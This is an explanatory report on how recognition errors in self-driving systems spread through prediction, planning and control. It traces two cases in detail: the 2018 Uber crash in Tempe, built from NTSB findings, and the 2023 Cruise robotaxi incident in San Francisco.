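# Unexplained recognition errors in autonomous systems: how they spread into decisions and how failures are traced back

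## How a self-driving system turns sensor data into motion, and what counts as an unexplained error

An autonomous driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle without a human at the controls. Engineers have traditionally built such systems as a pipeline, in which each component takes the previous one's output as its input. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects, each with a type, position and speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning chooses the vehicle's path and speed, and control turns that plan into steering, throttle and braking. Another component, localisation, works out where the vehicle is.

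Almost everything after perception depends on the list of objects it produces. A recognition error, meaning a wrong output of perception, can therefore change what the vehicle does, though it often doesn't. When it does, people can't always work out why perception went wrong.

### From laser points to a steering angle

Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead of the car, close to the kerb. This section uses Autoware, an open-source driving system, to show what happens next because its documentation describes the messages between components in detail. Commercial operators publish much less about their systems.

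A self-driving car's sensors produce a large amount of data. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a test vehicle whose lidar, a sensor that measures distance by bouncing laser light off surfaces, produced 115,200 points per frame at ten frames a second. Each of its seven cameras added between 42 and 120 images a second. In such data, the cyclist is a small clump of points and a patch of pixels, neither labeled as a person on a bicycle.

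In the default perception set-up described in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, a neural network called CenterPoint reads the lidar points and proposes objects, each with a position, shape, class and score. The threshold for keeping an object is a score of 0.35, so a cyclist who scores 0.36 in one frame and 0.34 in the next drops off the network's list. A second method, which does not use machine learning, runs alongside and groups neighbouring points into clusters. Autoware's *Perception component design* defines a fixed set of twelve object classes, including BICYCLE, PEDESTRIAN and UNKNOWN, and lists "error-free recognition" as a non-goal.

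Perception also includes a tracker, which matches new detections to the objects it is already following, gives each object an identity number and estimates its speed. An object's tracking history is the stored record of its past positions, which the tracker uses to work out its motion. The tracker sends out its list of objects ten times a second.

Prediction receives that list and adds possible future paths to each object. By default, Autoware derives these paths from the lanes on its map, so it might predict that the cyclist will probably continue along the lane but may turn at the junction. Planning receives these objects and some cruder information, which Autoware's *Planning* lists as the traffic signals, a grid of blind spots, and the lidar points of anything solid, with no shape or speed. Planning then produces a trajectory, a sequence of points that each have a position, a speed and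 an acceleration. For the cyclist, the trajectory might be a gentle swerve to the left and back. An Autoware-derived application in *Enabling Level-4 Autonomous Driving on a Single $1k Off-the-Shelf Card* (2021) produces a new plan ten times a second.

Control turns the trajectory into a target steering angle, speed and acceleration. According to Autoware's *Control*, two standard methods do this: model predictive control, which chooses the steering by predicting the vehicle's motion a short way ahead, and a PID controller, which continually corrects the gap between target and actual speed. Autoware's *Trajectory Follower Nodes* gives a default period between commands of 0.03 seconds, or about 33 commands a second.

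These rates don't need to match because many components run on their own timers and pick up the newest message available, as Autoware's *Task scheduling* explains. The drawback is that a late stage does not stop the ones after it. In the 2021 application, the vehicle needs a command every 10 milliseconds, and if perception misses its deadline, control still issues one using old information.

In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) counted more than 100 messages a second in Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu. Anyone reconstructing the thirty seconds before a crash therefore starts with more than 3,000 messages, and a single planning message can hold over a thousand numbers.

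Engineers train some of these stages on data and write others by hand. In default Autoware, the main object detector and the traffic-light recognisers are neural networks, while tracking, prediction, planning and control are ordinary code. In other systems, prediction is often a network too. Wan and colleagues describe the typical mix as networks for detection and prediction and programmed software for decisions. Autoware also offers learned alternatives for both prediction and planning. An engineer can step through a hand-written planner to find the faulty rule, but can't do the same with a detector, because its millions of learned numbers contain no such rule.

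### One network instead of several stages

The alternative is a single "end-to-end" neural network that turns sensor data directly into a path or steering commands. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building such systems, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Tesla used to have separate modules, which its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said were "so much easier to debug", but he said human values had proved very hard to put into code (Understanding AI, *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*).

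There is also a technical case against separate stages. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attribute the problem to the interfaces between stages. A team may tune its detector for scores that have little to do with good planning, and the list of objects omits information that was in the sensor data. (A cyclist's glance over the shoulder is a useful hint of a turn, but a message with fields for class, shape and speed cannot include it.) *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) goes further and argues that end-to-end learning is already displacing the pipeline as the industry's main strategy.

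That may well be right about the direction, but the label "end-to-end" covers very different designs. Guan and colleagues call it overloaded because many systems that carry it still produce objects, maps and forecasts internally. These systems count as end-to-end because training adjusts all their parts together to improve the final driving. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the robotaxi company Waymo, describes the company's own model of this kind. The training signal runs from the driving output back to the sensor inputs, but the model also outputs objects and road layout in a form that other software can check. A separate layer then checks every trajectory the model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that layer non-negotiable and warns that a pure sensors-to-steering network risks failures nobody can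 understand. Waymo has an interest in this argument because, as Axios points out, the standards it recommends also favour its own head start.

Tracing an error depends heavily on whether the system produces an intermediate output that engineers can inspect. Engineers who know what was in the street can compare it with Waymo's list of objects. This checks only part of what the later part of the model receives, because it also receives embeddings, long rows of numbers whose meaning the network settled during training. A correct object list could therefore accompany a misleading embedding. When a network has no readable list, engineers are left with general neural-network analysis. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) think such analysis offers limited insight into driving, so they exclude these systems from their review of debugging methods, *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous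 Driving Systems*.

### What perception gets wrong

With the cyclist as the example, the main kinds of recognition error look like this:

- Missed object: the cyclist is in the lidar points but not on the list.
- Invented object: the list contains a cyclist where there is only a reflection in a shop window.
- Wrong label: the cyclist appears as a pedestrian, or as UNKNOWN.
- Wrong position, size or speed: the list puts the cyclist half a metre nearer the kerb than the real one. The error may flicker from frame to frame or stay constant.
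- Broken track: the cyclist passes behind a van and comes out as a new object with no history, or swaps identity numbers with another cyclist.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) identifies missed objects, spurious objects and identity switches as errors that lead to wrong forecasts and then to unsafe driving. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) groups errors more broadly, as control theorists do, into random jumps, measurement noise and bounded bias. It uses a perception error model, which replaces the perception system with a statistical description of its errors.

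Delay can make a result wrong even if it was correct when the sensors took their readings. A car travelling at 15 metres a second moves 1.5 metres in a tenth of a second, so even a slightly old position is wrong. Overload can also make the system drop frames altogether. *ADPerf* (2025) reports that Apollo dropped 52.7% of lidar frames when it was fed 20 a second.

The number of such errors is a poor guide to danger. In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2020) objected that the usual scores measure how accurate perception is but not how its errors affect decisions. An error of half a metre in a cyclist's position matters a great deal if the car is about to overtake, but hardly at all if the cyclist is on the far side of a wide road.

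### What becomes of an error downstream

An error propagates when it changes the outputs of later stages. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, stress that an upstream error makes a downstream error more likely but does not guarantee it. It is useful to distinguish four outcomes.

The planner may pass on the error at roughly its original size. If a cyclist is half a metre closer than the list shows and the planner aims for a metre of clearance, the actual clearance is half a metre.

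Prediction can easily amplify an error because it extends present motion into the future. A mistake of half a metre per second in the cyclist's sideways speed becomes a two-metre error in position after four seconds, which is enough to put the predicted cyclist in the car's lane. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on vehicle sensors, states as a general rule that prediction can turn a false object at medium range into a predicted conflict close to the car.

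A later stage may absorb an error and still produce the right output. Autoware's tracker, for example, keeps an object when one detector misses it, so the planner never receives the gap. But Zhang and colleagues note that tracking can also turn an error present in only some frames into a continuous one, so a tracker may also keep an object that doesn't exist. Backups absorb errors only to the extent that their inputs differ from the main system's. Autoware's emergency braking uses the same object list as the planner, so it has a chance of reacting to a cyclist missing from that list only because it also reads the lidar points directly.

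A recognition error may stay hidden until the scene changes. If perception labels a cyclist waiting at the kerb as a fixed obstacle, the planned path around the cyclist works while the cyclist stands still. The wrong label starts to matter when the cyclist pushes off.

Which of these happens depends partly on how much information the messages contain. "Bicycle" alone tells the planner less than "probably a bicycle, possibly a pedestrian". *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two pipelines that passed on different amounts of this uncertainty, and the one that included it handled complex simulated traffic better.

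That simulation ran in closed loop, meaning that the system's actions changed what it sensed next, as they always do in real driving. A car that swerves to avoid an object that isn't there may end up with a van between its sensors and the real cyclist, so the first error leads to a second. Guan and colleagues describe a similar problem in networks that learn by imitating human drivers, where errors compound once the car leaves the situations its training covered. The loop can also help, since a car usually collects more lidar points from a doubtful object as it approaches. A replayed recording shows neither effect. Waymo compares it to stepping into a video in which the traffic moves but doesn't respond to what the car does.

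Closed loops also make it hard to tell which component caused a failure. Shaw and colleagues point out that each component runs hundreds or thousands of times in one test drive, and its outputs keep feeding back into the sensor data. Pan and colleagues add that, even without this feedback, an error a component makes on good input (a primary error) looks identical in a log to one triggered by bad input (a propagated error).

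### Three ways to explain an error

"Why did it fail?" can ask for quite different things.

An explanation by place identifies which component went wrong and, ideally, which of its outputs was wrong, such as the detector's output for the frame 2.3 seconds before impact. Software engineers call the search for the fault's location "fault localisation".

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have prevented the failure. Wan and colleagues base their method on counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if perception had classified the object correctly. The change can also be in the scene (no low sun) or in the timing. Often any one of several changes, such as a correct label or a lower speed, would have been enough, so a counterfactual explanation doesn't necessarily identify a single cause.

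An explanation by mechanism identifies which features of the image or point cloud pushed the network's score for the cyclist below the threshold, and what in the training gave those features that effect.

Investigators can have one of these without the others. They may establish that the detector dropped the cyclist and that the car would otherwise have braked in time, but not know why the score fell. Engineers may also understand well why a detector gives low scores to cyclists in heavy rain, but be unable to show that this weakness played any part in a particular crash.

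An error is unexplained when investigators know that it happened but not what caused it inside the recognising component. They may still know where it arose and what would have happened without it. The cause may not be known yet simply because the vehicle didn't store the sensor data or nobody has run the analysis. A gap in one investigation is little evidence that the error is unexplainable in principle, a far stronger claim that some writers make about advanced AI in general. Anyone with the network's learned numbers and the recorded input can recompute every step that led to the wrong output. The hard part is finding an account of those steps that is short enough to understand and still good enough to predict the next error.

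## Uber in Tempe, 2018: changing labels erased a pedestrian's movement

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

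Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and the system tracked her until the collision, but it kept changing its label for her and never settled on "pedestrian". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed those seconds from data that Uber supplied. The reconstruction appears in its *Vehicle Automation Report* and, with more precise speeds, in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

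### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was heading north at about 44 mph in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left to its right, where there was no crosswalk. She crossed the beginnings of two left-turn lanes, then the left through lane, then entered the car's lane. Uber's system could label a detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.

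| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | Radar detects her and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | Lidar detects her, with no history and no speed |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | No reaction to her |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, beside the car | No reaction to her |
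| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between static and along the left through lane | No reaction to her |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | No reaction to her |
| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left through lane, beside the car | No reaction to her |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly in the car's path | System plans to steer round her on the right |
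| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Steering plan no longer works; one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane; fully in its path | Suppression ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No change | No change | Operator takes the wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0 | No change | No change | Impact at about 39 mph |

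The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed from about 45 to 43 mph by 1.2 seconds before the impact, but only because the system had planned a right turn at the next junction.

### How a new label changed the predicted path

Uber's prediction stage worked out where an object would go using the object's tracking history and its goal, meaning where things of that kind usually head.

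The system assigned each object a goal based on its label. If it labelled something in a traffic lane as a vehicle or a bicycle, it generally assigned the goal of travelling along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal, treated it as stationary, and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

Whenever the perception system changed an object's label, the prediction system stopped using the object's earlier positions, as if it had just appeared. The data still contained a continuous series of detections of something moving across the road, but this rule kept the prediction system from connecting them into a path.

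While Herzberg was still to the left of the car's lane, the system predicted that she would stay there if it classified her as static, or travel alongside the car if it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle in the next lane. It never predicted that she would cross the car's path, which was the only movement that led to a collision, so the planner had no predicted collision to brake for. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the crash as a breakdown between perceiving and acting, which is accurate but omits the prediction stage, where changing labels led to a confident prediction of no conflict.

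By 1.5 seconds before impact, the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane. Because the system had lost track of her movement, it took her for a stationary object and planned to pass her on the right. She was walking to the right, and within 0.3 seconds there was no longer room to pass.

The discarded history does not fully explain the wrong prediction. At 3.9 seconds the "vehicle" label had lasted for 0.3 seconds, so the system had some history, which it used together with the goal to predict travel along the left lane. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres a second, a person moves about 40 centimetres in that time. Perhaps a few seconds of sideways movement would have outweighed the assumption that vehicles follow lanes. The NTSB doesn't describe how the software weighed movement history against that assumption, and it notes that prediction also depended on many other factors.

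After the first press accounts, Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist in Bielefeld, wrote a mailing-list post titled *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (Ladkin, 2019). He pointed out that the system could not have a rule for braking before a moving object on a collision course, whatever the object was, because it restarted the trajectory from zero at each new label. He thought any decent process for identifying hazards would have caught this.

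A computer could have checked for the changing labels and treated them as a warning. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the Tempe crash to motivate a testable rule that a new object must get a class within one second and keep it until it disappears. In the table, the object breaks this rule 4.2 seconds before impact, when its label changed from "other" to "vehicle" 1.4 seconds after the first detection. This was three seconds before the system recognised an emergency. (The check would have to treat the relabelled object as the same object, which Uber's prediction stage didn't do.) The rule can't catch a label that is wrong but steady, and checking the paper's looser version, a correct class in four frames out of five, requires knowing the object's true class.

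### One second without braking

The system recognised that she was in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and then took no action for a second, as Uber had designed it to. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity, or jerk, the rate at which braking changes, above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³).

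In an emergency the system began "action suppression", holding back any planned braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. If the danger remained and braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision, the system braked up to those limits. If such braking could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

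Suppression began only when braking within the limits was already insufficient, and the car would be much closer a second later. Under the rules as the NTSB describes them, the system could therefore brake effectively after the pause only if the hazard had eased, for example because the person had moved on or the first reading had been wrong. If the hazard was real and persisted, the operator was the safeguard. Yet the system did not alert the operator when suppression began, and in Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

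Uber told investigators that it feared false alarms, in which a developmental system detected a hazard that wasn't there and made a violent manoeuvre. The worry was reasonable because, as Ladkin noted, a car that brakes hard where a human driver wouldn't is likely to be hit from behind. Uber's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. These figures are weak evidence of that risk at best, since the NTSB doesn't report how many of the 25 followed needless braking.

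Suppression therefore protected the car from reacting to false detections by delaying its response, even to real hazards. It relied on an attentive human to compensate for the delay.

### How much room the car needed

A short calculation shows when the system would have had to start braking to stop within its own limits.

At 45 mph the car travels 20.1 metres a second. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes take 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². During that build-up the car slows by 4.9 metres a second and covers about 26 metres. It is then travelling at 15.2 metres a second, and steady braking at 7 m/s² stops it in another 15.2² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 16.5 metres. The total is about 42 metres, which a car at 45 mph covers in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact.

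At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 23 metres from the pedestrian. The system recognised the danger roughly 0.9 seconds too late to stop, even without the pause. At the last moment when the car could still have stopped, the system labelled the pedestrian a "bicycle" and still predicted a path along the neighbouring lane.

This simplified calculation leaves out computing time, brake response and the slight slowdown for the turn. It also assumes the car must stop completely, though merely slowing down would give a person more time to walk clear.

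Braking at 7 m/s², a car travelling at 45 mph stops in about 29 metres. Uber's low limit on jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, increased that to 42 metres. By the same arithmetic, if the system had skipped its one-second pause and started braking within both limits 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 34 mph, compared with the actual 39. The pause, which many accounts dwell on, therefore made a fairly small difference by itself while the jerk limit was in place.

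Police tests found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity on that road. If the brakes had reached that level instantly 1.2 seconds before impact, the car would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of the pedestrian. This is a best case, because brakes take time to reach full force. Todd Humphreys, an engineer quoted in the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn't Set to Stop in an Emergency*, estimated from the NTSB's preliminary figures that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph over the last 1.3 seconds, which would have given her a better chance of surviving.

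The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that brakes automatically for pedestrians and cyclists, but it was off. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to move out of its path, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But the NTSB also cites a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, in which a standard XC90 approached a dummy crossing with a bicycle and either avoided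 it or slowed considerably.

### What the investigation explained

As more data came out, the public explanation of the crash shifted from the car's decision software to its recognition software. In May 2018, Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why Its Self-Driving Tech Didn't Prevent the Deadly Arizona Pedestrian Crash*, relayed a report that Uber suspected the software that decides whether to avoid an object. According to Fortune (2018), the NTSB's preliminary report later that month described a simple progression from unknown object to vehicle to bicycle. Only the full timeline showed that the system had switched labels repeatedly, discarding the pedestrian's movement history each time.

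That timeline shows how the error spread. The labels and the rules together explain why the system kept predicting no conflict and why it did not brake at the end. But neither NTSB report explains why the lidar-based classification alternated between vehicle and other for more than a second, then changed to bicycle, then to other, then back to bicycle.

The investigators ruled out some simple causes. The system reported no sensor failure during the trip, and Uber had calibrated the sensors five days earlier. Darkness also poorly explains the lidar's behavior, since lidar supplies its own light. But the reports don't give the scores behind each label, the classifier's training examples, or how it responded to similar shapes. The labels may have changed because a person walking beside a bicycle combines features of two classes, but nobody tested this idea in either report, and it wouldn't obviously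 explain the label "vehicle".

The cameras' role is also unclear. Uber's system combined lidar, radar and camera data, giving priority to some sources and to recent observations. After the first radar detection, every label in the timeline came from lidar. Herzberg becomes visible in the system's forward camera recording about two seconds before impact. The NTSB doesn't report what label, if any, the camera data supported at that point, or why the data didn't change the outcome.

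The recognition error therefore counts as unexplained under the definition used here, even though its consequences are among the best documented of any crash. The final report's only general comment on the misclassification is that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. That is also true of systems that identify objects correctly, so it doesn't explain why this one failed.

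### The missing crosswalk

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and that the design did not consider jaywalkers. The final report repeats this explanation, which fits poorly with the rest of the NTSB's account.

Yet a few pages earlier, the same investigators write that the system gave pedestrians away from crosswalks no explicit goal. It could still predict their path from their observed velocity, as long as it continued to detect them as pedestrians. This rule would never have applied if the system could not label anyone a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

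The NTSB is more careful in the final report's analysis chapter, where it states that the system could detect and identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. It attributes the wrong path prediction to a combination of the missing pedestrian label, the loss of history when labels changed and the missing jaywalking goal.

The lack of a crosswalk most likely explains why a pedestrian label would have come without a goal, but not why the system never applied that label. The classifier may have used the map and given lower pedestrian scores to objects far from a crosswalk, which would make the original sentence literally true, but neither report describes such an input.

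Many retellings have kept the stronger claim. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude Toward Safety* stated that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) still attributes the misclassification to a system that had "not been programmed to classify a jaywalker".

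If the problem was a missing rule about jaywalking, engineers can write the rule. But if the classifier failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle, it might fail the same way on a crosswalk, where that rule would not apply.

Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company's training course for operators included motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, but its prediction software handled jaywalking only as a fallback.

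### Uber's changes and the re-run of the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed almost every step in the sequence. The prediction system now kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing between junctions. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. With the same 7 m/s² of braking, the higher jerk limit cuts the calculated stopping distance at 45 mph from 42 metres to about 32. After Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency, Volvo's emergency braking also stayed on.

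Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, but the evidence comes from driving at up to 25 mph. The car in Tempe was travelling nearly twice as fast.

The NTSB asked Uber to assess these changes, so Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that the new version detected Herzberg and correctly labelled her a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also reported that the software then predicted she would cross into the car's path and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, which would have prevented the collision.

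The result is good evidence that the newer software would have handled this scene, but much weaker evidence about which change made the difference, because the September version included all the changes to prediction and braking "as well as other changes". None of the listed changes to prediction or braking would produce the most striking result, the early label, so something in recognition must have improved as well. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* mentions advances in pedestrian and bicycle detection but does not describe them.

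Once the label was right, the re-run could not properly test some of the other repairs. If the label stayed "pedestrian", the new history rule would have no label change to handle. The car would also never reach the emergency that used to trigger suppression if it began braking four seconds ahead. The new jaywalking goal would not have helped Herzberg under the old labels, because the system assigned that goal only to pedestrians.

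To separate the effects, Uber would have had to re-run the crash changing one thing at a time, for instance preserving the history but keeping the old labels. Even then, the tests might not single out one cause. The NTSB reports no such tests, so the claim that discarding the history caused the crash remains an inference from the rules, though a strong one.

### The official cause

In November 2019 the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Records showed that her account was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and back up about one second before it. The investigators calculated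 that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash.

The board found that Uber contributed to the crash because it did not adequately assess safety risks, oversee its operators effectively, or do enough to prevent "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. It attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The board also found that Herzberg contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona by overseeing testing insufficiently.

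Uber had no standalone division for operational safety and no formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, removing the person who might have kept the other alert, even though the design of the braking system depended on an alert operator. Its cars had cameras facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, even though Uber had identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018.

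Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects that the board accepted the evidence that people are bad at monitoring reliable machines and then named the operator as the probable cause anyway. He suspects that agencies reserve that term for whoever had the last chance to intervene. He also complains that the contributing factors don't mention the driving system. (Green is mistaken in one detail: he writes that the system identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at 1.2 seconds, when the label was "bicycle".)

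Green is right about the wording of the official cause, but the findings also cover the software. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable risk of its system's limitations, including the system's inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. The board expected misrecognition from a system under development, and asked why no other safeguard prevented that error from harming a pedestrian. IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019) reports that Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, described the actions of both the driving system and the operator as symptoms of the ineffective safety culture.

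The board's approach is sensible for preventing another crash, since a second operator or working emergency braking can help whatever the reason for a wrong label. It also let investigators reach their conclusions without explaining the classifier. None of the board's six recommendations was to find out why the labels changed. The only one addressed to Uber was to finish setting up its safety management system.

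## Cruise in San Francisco, 2023: a misread collision led the car to drive on

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco moments after another car had thrown her into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then set off again because its software had misclassified the collision, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

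Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published both reports together, with much of Exponent's blacked out. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, merged their timelines.

### From the crosswalk to the first stop

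The empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light in the right-hand of two lanes, with a human-driven Nissan to its left. Cruise's lidar had detected the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before the car hit her, and the system labelled her correctly and kept tracking her. After the light turned green, she stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way.

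The software correctly predicted that she would clear the car's lane in time, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed in front of it. Koopman objects that California's road rules call for slowing down near a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and that a slower car would have had more time to react to what came next.

By 4.8 seconds before impact, the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. The planner checked both paths against the Cruise car's own trajectory but not against each other. The data were correct, but no later stage used them to anticipate that collision.

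The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver later fled. She tumbled from the bonnet to the roof, then fell off to the right. Within a second of that impact, the Cruise system was tracking her only intermittently. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. About half a second after she landed, the car sent its first braking command in response to "occupied space" ahead, which it had not reliably identified as a person. It had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it hit her. The left front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact.

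Exponent concluded that the car might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a brake command at 0.78 seconds, when she landed in the lane, would have avoided contact completely. The calculation assumes an instant reaction, and Exponent was probably right that a human driver could not have stopped. But the Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before she landed, so a system that braked in response to a collision in the next lane would have had considerably more time.

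### Why the car moved again

The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. It had requested help from Cruise's remote operators in Arizona, but it was already pulling over when they connected, within five seconds of the impact.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the rule behind this. A component called the Collision Detection Subsystem detects an impact and determines what the car does next. In many cases the car pulls over out of traffic, and in others it stays where it is, depending on what the car hit, where on the car the impact fell and how severe it seemed. On 2 October, a frontal impact would have led to an emergency stop, whereas a side impact led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the lane at the edge of the road and stops.

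The rule makes some sense, because a person who collides with the side of a car seems less likely to end up in front of its wheels, and a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane is also a hazard. San Francisco officials had complained for months about Cruise cars blocking roads, and Koopman suspects that this pressure shaped the rule, though the published reports don't confirm it. The stated aim was a "minimal risk condition", an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, such a stop isn't necessarily the safest option.

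The following table reconstructs the choice from Exponent's analysis and the recall filing.

| Input | What the system had | What was true | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Collision | Collision | Start a post-collision response |
| Object type | Not a vehicle | Pedestrian | None, because both fell in the same category |
| Point of impact | Side | Front | Pull over instead of making an emergency stop |
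| Present location | Not an acceptable place to stop | Already in the outermost lane | Drive on instead of staying put |

The subsystem misjudged the point of impact because it had the pedestrian's position wrong. It determines the point of impact from the tracked object's position just before contact. It relied on lidar for that position, and at such close range the lidar sensors could not detect most of the pedestrian. They detected only one raised leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. With so few consistent detections, the system placed her beside the car rather than in front of it.

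According to Exponent, the pedestrian's label made no difference, unlike in Tempe, where changing labels had erased a pedestrian's movement history. Cruise's collision rules put every object that wasn't a motor vehicle or similarly large in the same category as a pedestrian. Koopman's description of the car as "forgetting" the pedestrian is therefore slightly misleading. The system had lost her track, but its collision response still presumed that it had hit a person. The car then drove off without consulting a human because the rule allowed that after a side impact. Koopman's stronger objection is to the rule itself. He thinks a car that may have hit somebody should wait for a human to look.

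The location error came from the map, which mislabelled the edge of the car's lane. The car was already in the outermost traffic lane, with a bike lane between it and the kerb, and this position met the location requirement for the stop it was attempting. Because of the mislabelling, the software searched for another place to stop.

Exponent calls the side-impact finding the root cause and the map error a contributing factor, but their roles look more alike than those names suggest. The car would have made an emergency stop if it had identified the point of impact correctly, and it would apparently have stayed put despite that mistake if its map had been right. The ranking makes more sense as a guide to prevention, because a correct map would not have helped if the same thing had happened in an inner lane, where the car would still have had a reason to move.

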